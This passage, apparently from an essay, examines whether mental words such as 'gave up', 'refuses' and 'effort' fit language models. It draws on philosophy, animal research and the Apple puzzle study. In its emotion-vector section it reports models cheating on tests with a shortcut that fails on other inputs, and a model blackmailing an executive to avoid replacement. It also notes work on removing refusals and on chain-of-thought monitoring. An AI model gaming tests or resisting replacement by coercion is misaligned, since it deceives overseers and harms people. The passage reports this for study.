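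They applied this to 158,847 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024 that mention a system, network or model. They report that the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34 to 40 percent, and from just over 40 to 48 percent among papers about large language models. Their graph of the same data shows much lower shares, between about 12 and 30 percent, so the upward trend is easier to trust than the level. In 41,836 computational linguistics abstracts, the share rose from 5 percent in 2007 to 11 percent in 2022. Papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue had the highest rates, and papers on older subjects such as syntax had some of the lowest.

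The measure also picks up words that critics don't object to. The verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences include "understand", "mislead" and "hallucinate", but also "train", "prompt" and "require". A researcher who writes that she trained a model isn't claiming that it has a mind. Some of the increase may therefore come from more papers discussing training and prompting. A count also can't show that the words do any harm. They might mislead the public about what models can do, mislead researchers about what they have found, or narrow what researchers try, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

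### Effects on the public

Several experiments on whether human-like descriptions make people trust a system more have had mixed results. In 2024 Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, with or without human-like terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like terms. Trust seemed to depend more on the kind of product combined with the kind of human-like wording than on such wording by itself.

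Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans use a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system". When it said "I", people rated its information as more accurate and less risky, but only in one of the contexts tested. Adding a spoken voice affected accuracy ratings more generally.

A flattering description can also backfire. Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020) told 260 people that they would be using an AI agent, but a hidden person operated it. The researchers likened the agent to a toddler for some participants and to a trained professional for others. People who expected less competence rated the agent better after using it. In a separate study, however, people were more eager to try systems that sounded more competent.

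Words for feelings may affect people's trust in a model differently from words for intelligence. In an experiment, Clara Colombatto and colleagues (2025) asked 410 people how far they thought a language model had various mental states, then let them revise their answers to questions after seeing its advice. Those who thought it more intelligent took more of its advice. Those who thought it had more capacity for experience, such as feeling emotions, tended to take less. This is only a correlation, but it counts against the idea that seeing any human quality in a machine makes people trust it more.

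The clearest sign of harm comes from an experiment on showing people a model's chain of thought. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the experiment, which members of their group ran. Participants could not check the model's answers, and those who saw the chain of thought, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. The paper does not report the number of participants or the size of the effect. The experiment varied what people saw rather than what it was called, so it supports a warning about text that looks like human thinking more than a ban on the word "thinking".

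None of these experiments tested "gave up" or "unwilling" as a description of a failure. Those words could make a model sound less dependable but more able, since they suggest it could have finished. To test this directly, researchers could describe the same failure in different ways, such as "wrote fewer tokens", "gave up" and "was unable to continue", and ask readers whether the model would succeed if told to keep going.

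### Effects on researchers

Kambhampati and colleagues are more worried about their own profession. In their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they ask researchers to call the text a model produces before its answer "intermediate tokens" instead of a "reasoning trace" or "thinking trace". They accept that producing these tokens improves the answers, and they don't object to studying how. But they reject the assumption that people can read the tokens to learn how the model reached its answer. Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which models trained on wrong or irrelevant intermediate text still gave good answers.

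One of their examples is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek's researchers reported in R1's text. When a person says "aha", something has usually just become clear to them. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a model has no such internal state, and that the word only gives the next pass through the network one more token to work with. They are right that the word alone is poor evidence of a realisation. But the network also computes a huge number of internal values before it produces each token, and some of those might register that an approach has failed. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out whether they do, and ruling it out in advance is as unjustified as assuming it.

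The same paper criticises treating the length of a model's text as a measure of its effort. DeepSeek's researchers took the growing length of R1's chains of thought during training as a sign that it was learning to reason. Kambhampati's group argues that the training method divides the reward for a correct answer equally among the tokens, which encourages longer text whether or not the model is learning to reason. In another experiment, the group trained a model on records of a search program solving complicated mazes, then gave it a grid with no walls, where the program would have had almost nothing to do. The model often produced extremely long text, and in many cases reached its length limit, so the length did not reflect the difficulty of the problem.

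That model was trained only on mazes, so the result may not apply to general-purpose models. Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the number of tokens that reasoning models produce with how hard people have to think, and concluded that the two are similar, though other researchers have disputed their interpretation. Perhaps token counts track difficulty on familiar kinds of problem but not on unfamiliar ones, as happened with the maze model. If so, calling token counts "effort" would be reasonable in some experiments and misleading in others.

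Avoiding human words is also harder than it sounds. Kambhampati and colleagues write that R1 will "babble pages and pages of text" and call its output "mumblings". These words are no more neutral than "thinking", because they make the model sound foolish.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers don't share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Some people took this as a new compound name, but she may have signed for the water and then for the bird. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, at first thought that Nim was making sentences, but later found from video recordings that many of Nim's signs repeated what his teachers had just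 signed.

Summerfield and colleagues think that the ape researchers saw human traits too quickly, relied too much on anecdotes and had no clear theory to test. They think research on scheming risks the same mistakes. A single line about a tedious puzzle is the kind of anecdote they warn about. However, Terrace changed his mind because of better evidence, and he could hardly have tested whether Nim made sentences without using the word "sentence".

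The computer scientist Murray Shanahan gives more practical advice in *Talking About Large Language Models*. Suppose somebody types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and a model continues with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan points out that, strictly, we have asked which words are likely to come next, given the patterns in a vast body of human text, though it is natural to say that the model knows who walked on the Moon. He doesn't think we can avoid words such as "knows" altogether, but advises researchers to keep reminding themselves how the systems work. In later work with colleagues, he suggested describing a chatbot as playing a role. We can then say that R1 produced the words of a character facing a dull job, without deciding whether anything was bored.

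### Effects on what gets studied

Ibrahim and Cheng think the vocabulary is only the most visible part of the problem. They identify five assumptions behind it, one for each stage of a language model's life cycle. The assumption about training is that human-like methods work best. For instance, tokens usually follow human words, although some recent systems work directly on bytes, the small units in which computers store text. Developers also have models work through problems in ordinary language, whereas Shibo Hao and colleagues fed a model's internal output back into it without turning it into words.

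Readable chains of thought can also have drawbacks. R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first version of R1, mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the company then trained a more readable version, which gave worse answers. Their group also found that R1's long, rambling text was more useful for training a smaller model than text that people found easier to follow. These results are a reason to question whether chains of thought should look human. But some safety researchers want to keep chains of thought readable so that people can monitor models, which they could no longer do if developers cared only about accuracy. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that this monitoring may be an illusion.

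The assumption about alignment (making models behave as people want) is that models should reason explicitly about human values. For example, Ibrahim and Cheng describe researchers who look for signs of discomfort in a model's text when they suspect it is only pretending to comply. But developers may have trained the model to write that way, in which case these signs reveal little. Ibrahim and Cheng instead suggest detailed rules for particular roles, such as assistant or teacher, and methods from control engineering that keep a system's output within set limits.

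They also question the assumption that we should measure models' abilities as we measure people's. Human exams can miss faults that people don't have. For example, Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that a model's success can depend on how common a task or an answer is in the text it learned from. The fourth assumption is that when a model behaves like a person, we should judge it as we would a person or attribute human-like intentions to it, as people do when they use words like "hallucination", "deception" and "sycophancy" (excessive agreement with the user). Someone who thinks of a model as a flatterer may tell it to be more independent, when examining its training data might be more useful. The remaining assumption is that using a model is like talking to a person. Chat windows encourage people to write as they would to a colleague, although models often respond better to structured instructions.

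These examples show that alternatives exist, but not that human words have held them back, since researchers developed all of them while the vocabulary was becoming more common. Showing that the words narrow research would require evidence, for example, that groups who avoid them try a wider range of methods. Even then, trying more methods might be what leads those groups to avoid the words. Ibrahim and Cheng also acknowledge that thinking about models in human terms has been productive and credit it with helping to inspire chain-of-thought prompting. They recommend that researchers use both this approach and the alternatives.

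## The case for keeping some mental words

A mental word such as "refuses" is often the shortest way to say what a model would write on other occasions, which a neutral record of one occasion leaves out. If a colleague tells us that a model refuses to write phishing emails, we expect it to turn down a reworded request tomorrow and still help with an ordinary business email. We couldn't predict either from "The model wrote 40 tokens and no email." Someone who keeps mental words for this reason can still agree with much of what the critics say. A token count doesn't measure discouragement, and McDermott was right that a name can pass for an explanation. Because this defence is about prediction, it also doesn't require anyone to believe that the model feels anything.

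### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the best-known version of this defence in 1971, partly by thinking about chess computers. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we work from the laws of physics and the state of the system's parts. In the design stance, we assume the system works as its maker intended, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as if it had beliefs and aims, work out what it ought to do given them, and predict that it will do that.

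Suppose a chess program's queen is under attack. A player who assumes that the program has noticed the threat and wants to win can predict that it will move or defend the queen, without knowing anything about its code. Working out the same move from the voltages in the chips would be practically impossible. In Dennett's view, if such assumptions reliably predict the program's moves, there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs.

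Dennett argued that saying a dropped stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing to what physics already predicts easily. This was his reply to the possible objection that the approach is too generous. He later argued that with people, the intentional stance picks up something that physics alone would miss. For example, Martians might be able to calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body as he orders shares by telephone. But unless they also treated him as wanting the shares, they wouldn't see that he could have typed the order with the same result.

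The stance is least helpful when something goes wrong, because it assumes the system does what makes sense. If the chess program gives away its queen for nothing, we stop asking what it wanted and look for a bug. When people say that a model "gave up", they are usually trying to explain a failure. That would be an explanation of Dennett's kind only if we could identify an aim that made stopping sensible, such as keeping answers short, and find signs of the same aim in the model's other answers.

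### McCarthy's conditions

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", agreed with Dennett about the reasons for using mental words but wanted criteria for applying a particular word to a particular machine. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that ascribing a mental quality to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it.

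McCarthy ascribed three beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs these to understand a thermostat. But the same beliefs can be ascribed to thermostats that measure temperature by different mechanisms, just as the same wish can be ascribed to a stockbroker who types and one who telephones. He also denied that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", and pointed out that the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

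Mental words become more useful when something breaks. When it got too hot upstairs in McCarthy's house, he wondered whether one thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or another mistakenly believed that the water was. In fact, a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck. Distinguishing a false belief from an inability helps with the repair, since the two faults need different parts. Similarly, someone whose program won't run on a shared computer can ask whether the system believes he has used up his quota, and can often check without reading much of the code.

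McCarthy placed conditions on the whole set of beliefs we ascribe to a machine. The set should include the obvious consequences of the beliefs in it, change sensibly as information comes in, stay fairly consistent, and make the machine's actions look reasonable given its goals. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need, so we ascribe none to a stone.

One of his examples is close to the dispute about "unwilling" models. He asked when we could properly say that a machine knows a customer wants a flight to Boston, and can book it, but won't. His answer relied on defining an output as deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To apply this definition to a language model, we would have to find something in it that functions as an intention, change only that, and see whether the output changed.

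McCarthy also ascribed mental qualities to machines one at a time, because he thought the machines of his day had few such qualities and that these varied from machine to machine. He doubted that intelligent behaviour would require love or hate. His argument for saying that a machine "believes" something therefore doesn't support saying that it "resents" something.

### Animals that give up and buyers who are willing

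Ecologists have used "giving up" as a technical term for decades. In 1976 Eric Charnov worked out when an animal should leave a patch of food that it is using up. If it gains g(t) units of food in t minutes, and the next patch is T minutes away, it does best to leave when

g′(t) = g(t) / (t + T).

The left side is the rate at which food is still coming in, and the right side is the average rate over the whole cycle of travelling and feeding. Suppose a bird collects 10√t berries in t minutes at a bush. If the bushes are four minutes apart, it should stay for four minutes and leave with 20 berries, when its intake has fallen to 2.5 a minute. If they are nine minutes apart, it should stay for nine minutes, until its intake has fallen to 1.7 a minute. To test such predictions, researchers measure the giving-up time, the interval between an animal's last find and its departure.

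The giving-up density is the amount of food left in a patch when an animal stops foraging there. Brown (1988), in *Patch use as an indicator of habitat preference, predation risk, and competition*, measured it for four species of seed-eating rodents in Arizona. He mixed 3 grams of millet into 3 litres of sifted soil in trays, weighed what remained after a night or day of foraging, and identified the visitors by their footprints. In his theory, an animal should stop when its harvest rate only just makes up for the energy it burns, the risk from predators, and whatever else it could be doing. *Patch Use by Gerbils in a Risky Environment* describes a later test in an outdoor aviary. The gerbils left more food when barn owls were present and when extra seeds were available elsewhere.

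The term is justified because the gerbil stopped while there was still food it could have dug for, and because when it stopped depended on the disadvantages of continuing. Nobody had to decide whether the gerbil felt discouraged.

In economics, "willingness to pay" is the most money a person would give for something. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed measuring it by asking someone to name her highest price for an item, such as a mug, and then drawing a price at random. She buys the mug at the drawn price if it is no higher than hers, and otherwise keeps her money. Naming too high a price risks paying more than the mug is worth to her, and too low a price risks missing a bargain, so she does best to be honest. Willingness in this sense doesn't require enthusiasm, since she might pay £50 for a dental appointment that she dreads.

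These uses show that "give up" and "willing" need not refer to feelings. But to claim that a model gave up in this sense, researchers would need to vary the cost of continuing and show that the stopping point moves with it. One falling token count isn't enough, just as one tray of seeds on one night wouldn't be. It is also unclear what the cost would be, since a model doesn't burn fat or run out of money. One candidate is a penalty on long answers during training.

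### Hebb's chimpanzees

In the 1940s, staff at the Yerkes Laboratories of Primate Biology spent two years trying to describe the temperaments of adult chimpanzees without using human terms. They ended up with an "almost endless series of specific acts" in which they could find no order, the psychologist Donald Hebb reported in *Emotion in Man and Animal* (1946). When they went back to human words for emotions and attitudes, they could describe each animal quickly, and newcomers who heard these descriptions could handle the chimpanzees more safely.

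Hebb used "emotion" to mean a state of the nervous system, inferred from behaviour, that makes certain kinds of action more likely. He did not claim to know what the animals felt. A colleague who heard a chimpanzee described as "shy", for example, would know that it avoided unfamiliar people but not familiar ones. An observer who had seen the animal only once could not have distinguished shyness from fear.

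His best example involves two chimpanzees who both attacked people. The staff put Bimba's attacks down to anger and Pati's to hatred. They remembered Bimba as attacking openly after some provocation, and Pati as stealthy. But when they kept records, they found that Bimba made more unprovoked attacks than Pati, and fairly often lured people within reach by seeming friendly. The real difference was in the rest of their behaviour, since Bimba usually sought contact with people and Pati rarely did. The words conveyed something true about each animal over several years, but they also led experienced observers to misremember individual attacks. A researcher who has decided that a model is discouraged could easily misread its chain of thought in the same way.

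The staff were also careful about when to use these words. They had known a chimpanzee called Shorty for two years, and he was often aggressive and often friendly, but nobody would name his attitude.

Hebb's case may not carry over to language models. The staff had watched 28 of their 30 chimpanzees daily for between 6 and 19 years, whereas many claims about a model's moods rest on a few transcripts. Researchers could fix this by running the same model on thousands of problems in a day. A bigger difficulty is that Hebb relied on how close chimpanzees are to us. He thought it "obvious nonsense" to discuss jealousy in an earthworm. Chimpanzees have nervous systems much like ours, so similar behaviour probably has similar causes. Language models write as we do because they learned from our writing, whereas chimpanzees do not learn to act angry from descriptions of anger.

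One failed attempt at neutral description doesn't show that every attempt must fail. Hebb wanted to begin with everyday words, find out what behaviour they depended on, and use the result to build better categories.

### "It's just a machine"

Some critics would reject all of this on the grounds that a language model is just a machine, or just predicts the next token. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025), Hussain, Mata and Wulff call such dismissals "Justaism", a label they take from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They object that these critics often don't say which ability the model lacks.

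The objection that language models only predict tokens assumes that a simple training objective produces a simple system. Some defenders of mental words reply that, by this reasoning, people are "just next-child producers", since evolution favoured whoever left the most descendants. They grant that the comparison is imperfect, because our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a collection of text, and competition for resources may also have mattered. But a critic would still have to show that such differences prevent a model from developing the ability in question. Developers also train most current models further, with other objectives.

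Defining thought as something only humans do makes it true that machines cannot think. Hussain and colleagues accept that this is logically valid but think it would hold back research. They note that scientists gained a great deal by applying words such as "emotion" and "self-awareness" to animals. A more moderate critic might demand strong evidence before using such words for machines, to guard against anthropomorphism. Hussain and colleagues agree that anthropomorphism is a danger, but reply that anthropocentrism is too.

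This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that calling a language model a machine settles the question. But it doesn't show that any mental word fits a language model, and Hussain and colleagues say they make no positive case. It also doesn't answer critics who name what the models lack, as the critics of "gave up" do.

### Five disputed words

People can use each disputed word to make claims at four levels, and each level needs its own evidence. Counting tokens or reading the output is enough to establish the measured behaviour. Establishing a disposition requires repeated trials under different conditions. To establish a motive, researchers have to change only the suspected reason and see whether the behaviour changes. Nobody has an agreed test for feelings in a machine, so the table gives only the feeling each word suggests. The last column shows what we would lose by using a neutral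 phrase instead.

| Word | Measured behaviour | Disposition and its test | Motive and its test | Feeling suggested | Neutral phrase, and the prediction it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | Stops without a correct answer, with room to write more | Stops sooner when success is less likely or costs more: vary both | Going on isn't worth the cost: change what the instructions or training reward | Discouragement | "Stopped": with more reason to finish, it would get further |
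| Willing | Does a task on request | Still does it at a higher cost, or with an alternative on offer: vary both | It favours the result over what it forgoes: change the result but not the work | Eagerness, or at least no reluctance | "Complied": it will comply up to a certain cost and then stop |
| Refuses | Writes that it won't help, and doesn't | Declines reworded requests but helps with similar harmless ones: try both | The request is harmful: remove the harm and keep most of the wording | Indignation | "Gave no answer": it is able to answer, and would if the request were harmless |
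| Effort | Number of thinking tokens | Writes more on harder problems: vary the difficulty and the kind of problem | More text improves the answer: train it where extra text doesn't help | Strain | "Token count": the next hard problem will also get more tokens |
| Overthinks | Tokens after the first correct answer | Often continues when it gains nothing: cut it short and compare scores | It is unsure of the answer: find and change an internal signal of confidence | Anxiety | "Kept writing": stopping it earlier would save text without lowering its score |

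The predictions in the last column are the best argument for keeping these words, but only where those predictions are true. "Gave up" implies that the model would get further if it had more reason to finish. If nobody has checked that, replacing "gave up" with "stopped" removes only a guess.

By this test "refuses" is the easiest to defend, because anyone with access to a model can reword a request or make it harmless and see what happens. "Effort" is easier to give up, because "thinking tokens" covers most of the same meaning and the extra prediction that comes with "effort" failed for the model that Kambhampati's group trained on mazes. "Overthinks" also includes a judgement that the further checking was wasted, though the same habit might catch a mistake on the next problem.

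### Emotion concepts inside a model

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic published the most direct evidence so far on whether emotional words correspond to anything inside a language model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, under instructions never to use the word itself. The researchers recorded the network's activations, the long lists of internal values it computes at each token, and calculated

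emotion vector = average activation in stories about that emotion − average over all the emotions.

They then removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral text. They measured how far the model's activations pointed along a vector as it processed new text. These measurements depended on more than emotional vocabulary. In a message from someone who had taken a painkiller for back pain, for example, they changed with the dose even though the other words stayed the same.

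The researchers could also add a vector to the activations or subtract it, which they call steering. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. On the usual version of that scale, the model would then choose the activity about 77 percent of the time over one it had previously chosen equally often. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the rating by 303 points.

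Steering also changed how often the model cheated. In one task, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than any honest method allowed. In 30 percent of runs without steering, it detected that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced and used a shortcut formula that would give wrong answers for other lists. It did this in every run with a little "desperate" added and in none with the same amount subtracted. Across seven such tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5 percent with "desperate" strongly subtracted to about 70 percent with it strongly added. In a separate test, an earlier version of the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered an executive's affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of runs without steering, 72 percent with "desperate" added, and none with it subtracted.

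These results are good evidence for a disposition, because changing one internal state changed what the model tended to do, in both directions and in quite different settings. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that many other factors must be involved. They tested only one model, so others may differ.

The evidence for a motive is weaker. A motive for cheating would be something like an aim to pass the tests, but the researchers changed an emotion concept rather than an aim. Adding "desperate" might make shortcuts more likely whatever the model's aim. The results also count against the simple idea that bad moods lead to bad behaviour, since adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common.

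Some of their observations involve the disputed words more directly. The "angry" vector was active when the model refused harmful requests. The "desperate" vector was active when the model wrote in its chain of thought that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do, and the "unsettled" vector was active while it repeatedly checked its answers. But the researchers found these cases by searching the transcripts with the strongest readings, so the cases don't show how often "angry" is active during refusals or "unsettled" during rechecking.

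The adding task fits badly with the idea that a model gives up because it is discouraged. In one run without steering, the model tried several honest methods, reported that Python couldn't meet the time limit, and stopped. With the "desperate" vector added, it never ended a run that way. The list of 171 words also includes "dispirited", "resigned" and "bored", so researchers could test discouragement by adding those vectors during a long puzzle and checking whether the model stops sooner. The text of one run with "desperate" added showed no sign of desperation, so a chain of thought can be an unreliable guide to mood.

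For the word "refuses", other work comes closer to McCarthy's machine that can do something but won't. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a single direction from a model's activations is enough to suppress its refusals. If the model then answers competently, it already had the ability, and something that researchers can locate was stopping it from helping.

None of this is evidence of feeling, as the Anthropic researchers say. They found their vectors using stories about characters, and the same vectors respond to the emotions of the user and of people in fiction. A novelist can work out what a desperate man would do next without being desperate. The readings also follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers add that lasting moods may be the wrong thing to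 look for in a Transformer, which can use earlier text at any point. They call what they found "functional emotions" and leave open whether a model could have experiences.

### What a useful word leaves unproved

We could use "desperate" as shorthand for the internal state that Sofroniew and colleagues found, which follows failed tests and makes cheating more likely. But in ordinary speech, the word also suggests that the model badly wants something, that reassurance would help, and that the state is lasting and unpleasant. The steering results establish none of this. We could test whether reassurance helps by adding a kind message after each failed test and counting how often the model cheats. We can also test whether the state lasts, and the readings so far suggest that it is brief. But there is no agreed test for whether it is unpleasant, even if the word proves useful for predicting cheating.

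The same caution applies when we carry a word from one experiment to another. "Refuses" may be the right word for a model that turns down a request for malware but writes a harmless program of the same length. If that model then stops halfway through a long puzzle, its behavior with malware is no reason to say that it is refusing to finish.

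## Did the models give up, or were they unable to go on?

Whether the models in Apple's study gave up is partly a question of fact. If they could have solved the larger puzzles by continuing, their failures are poor evidence about their ability, and "gave up" at least describes something they tended to do. If they couldn't have, the phrase is wrong, and their defenders can only argue that many people couldn't have solved the puzzles either.

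### The Apple experiment

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because they distrusted the usual mathematics tests. People scored higher on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, but models scored lower, possibly because the 2024 problems were in their training data. Puzzles also let the researchers make a problem larger without changing its rules.

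One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks. In checker jumping, n red checkers and n blue ones stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty space between them, and the player has to make the two colours trade places. A checker can slide forward into the empty space or jump forward over one checker of the other colour. With one of each colour, red slides, blue jumps over it, and red slides again. The puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so four of each colour take 24.

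In river crossing, a group of actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In blocks world, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks by moving one block at a time from the top of a stack.

The group mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model trained on R1's output. It collected 25 answers from each model for each puzzle size, and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move. Any legal solution counted as correct, even a roundabout one, but one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

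On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero or close to it. In one easy example, Claude found the three-move solution to the two-disk Tower of Hanoi and then went over it six more times. "Actually, I'm overthinking this," it wrote. But it also kept returning to an apparent misprint in the description of the goal, so at least some of the checking had an obvious cause.

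The models began using fewer thinking tokens near the problem size at which their scores collapsed, when they were mostly still far below their token limit. The drop was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. As Mirzadeh told Marcus, the models still failed at about the same size when the prompt included the solution algorithm.

The preprint's abstract ended by raising "crucial questions" about the models' "true reasoning capabilities". In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, Shojaee and colleagues kept the title but raised questions about the "nature" of those capabilities instead. The new wording fits the evidence better, because they measured where models fail on four puzzles and never defined true reasoning.

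### Four explanations and their predictions

There are four main explanations of the failures on large puzzles. The models may have been unable to work out the right moves. They may have made occasional slips, which add up over a long answer. They may have run out of room. Or their training may have left them with a tendency to avoid long answers, including some that they could have completed. "Gave up" fits only this last explanation. The four lead us to expect different things:

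| Explanation | First wrong move in a long answer | If asked for a few moves at a time | Puzzles with short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Can come early | Still fails | Fails if the puzzle is hard enough |
| Slips at a constant rate | Equally likely at every move | Most requests succeed, but the whole solution may not | Usually succeeds |
| Output limit | None before the text runs out | Succeeds | Succeeds |
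| Tendency to avoid long answers | None before the model starts to abbreviate | Succeeds | Succeeds, unless the answer takes a lot of working to find |

These explanations can also combine. For example, a model that skimps on its working may make more slips.

### The arithmetic of slips

If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes m moves without an error with probability pᵐ. It would complete all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle about 36 percent of the time at 99.9 percent accuracy per move, and about 90 percent of the time at 99.99 percent. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) calculate in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that even a model with 99.99 percent accuracy per move would complete the 13-disk puzzle, which takes 8,191 moves, in only about 44 percent of its attempts. They object that the Apple group never compared its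 results with such a baseline.

The results of these calculations depend on the unit in which accuracy is measured. In his comment on the Apple paper, Lawsen measures accuracy per token and assumes ten tokens per move. A model that gets 99.99 percent of its tokens right would get only about 99.9 percent of its moves right and fail the ten-disk puzzle nearly two times in three.

R1's results fit this account quite well. It solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2 percent of the time, which implies about 99.3 percent accuracy per move. At that rate it would solve the nine-disk puzzle, which takes 511 moves, about 3 percent of the time. Its collapse at nine disks is therefore close to what slips alone would produce at the same rate per move.

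Claude's results are harder to explain this way. As we saw, its score fell much more sharply between seven disks and eight than a constant rate of slips would allow. The errors also come too early. At the rate that fits the seven-disk score, only about 8 percent of eight-disk attempts would contain an error in the first 50 moves, but Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error typically came around move 40 or 50. Their figure covers several models, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

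The group also found that models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, although they got past move 100 with ten, and took this as a sign of inconsistency. The early moves with 12 disks are no harder, because the first 1,023 are the same as the ten-disk solution. To move 12 disks, the ten-line program in the section on criteria first moves 11 to the spare peg, and it begins that by moving ten to the goal peg. But if the errors were random slips, the first one would come at widely varying points in both puzzles, so a few early failures with 12 disks prove little. We would need to compare how far the models get on average before the first error in each puzzle.

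To test whether chance caused the failures, the researchers ran R1 at "temperature zero", a setting at which the model always picks the most likely token. R1 then failed at eight disks, slightly earlier than before. This counts against the idea that R1 knew the right move and occasionally picked another token by chance. It doesn't rule out other kinds of slips, because the most likely token can be wrong. Repeated runs at temperature zero should also produce nearly the same text, so 25 failures would be little more evidence than one.

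### Lawsen's comment and the limit on length

Lawsen's comment became the best-known defence of the models. According to The Decoder, he meant it as a joke and found its success "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as admitting that his "obvious satire" turned out to be indistinguishable from papers people submit in earnest. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calls it an "error-ridden joke". Even so, one of its points is correct.

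Running out of room can't explain the failures with eight disks, because at ten tokens per move the answer takes only 4 percent of the limit. Khan and colleagues estimate eight tokens per move, so the answer alone would fill the available space at about 13 disks. The scores in the Apple study collapsed several disks before that, so the estimate doesn't match the failures, although Khan and colleagues claim it does. The working also takes up space, as they point out, perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on moderately hard puzzles, but that leaves plenty for an eight-disk answer. The limit could explain failures with 13 disks or more, and the Apple group later removed those sizes from the study.

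Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. He says he could not afford enough trials for a reliable figure. The bigger problem is that a model may be able to reproduce this well-known program even if it can't carry out the steps, as with the ready-made programs discussed earlier.

He makes a better point about blocks world, where the prompt asked for the shortest solution but the simulator accepted any solution. Finding a solution is fairly easy, but no known method finds the shortest one quickly in every case. So a model that followed its instructions may have attempted a harder task than the one the researchers graded.

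Lawsen's strongest point is that some of the preprint's river-crossing puzzles have no solution. If the boat holds two people, the puzzle can be solved for up to three pairs of actors and agents. If it holds three, the limit is five pairs, and if it holds four, there is no limit. The preprint included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which every model was bound to fail.

Lawsen goes further and claims that the models lost marks for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems". That claim needs separate evidence. When Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini river-crossing puzzles without letting it run code, it sometimes declared solvable ones "logically impossible". When a model that makes this mistake calls an unsolvable puzzle impossible, that is only weak evidence that it recognized the puzzle as unsolvable.

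In their revised preprint, Shojaee and colleagues restrict the river crossings to fewer than six pairs. They explain that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, making the puzzle less suitable for testing planning. This is an indirect way of saying that the puzzle has no solution at that size. They add that their main finding still holds because most models already failed with three pairs. That much is correct, and the three-pair result is one of the most important in the study.

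### The evidence for a tendency to avoid long answers

Goedecke's main evidence that the models refused to start is DeepSeek-R1 output in which the word "impossible" is applied to writing out 1,023 moves by hand. He thinks the puzzle tests a different skill beyond eight or nine disks, because the model starts to look for a shortcut instead of working through the moves. But the next sentence in the passage he reproduces is "So I need a systematic method to list each move step by step." The stated plan was still to list every move, so the passage fits a search for a better method at least as well as it fits a refusal.

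Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is quoted in The Decoder as calling the fall in tokens "evidence of good judgment on the part of the models" because, he says, they were avoiding thousands of error-prone steps. But a model with good judgement would tell the user that it couldn't write out so many moves reliably and offer a program, rather than submit a long list with a mistake in it.

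The errors also fit badly with a refusal to start. In the Apple study, the models typically wrote about 100 legal moves of the ten-disk solution before making an illegal one. The researchers also analysed only answers that listed moves in the requested format. If that filter worked as they describe, the failures would not have included answers that merely explained why the list was too long.

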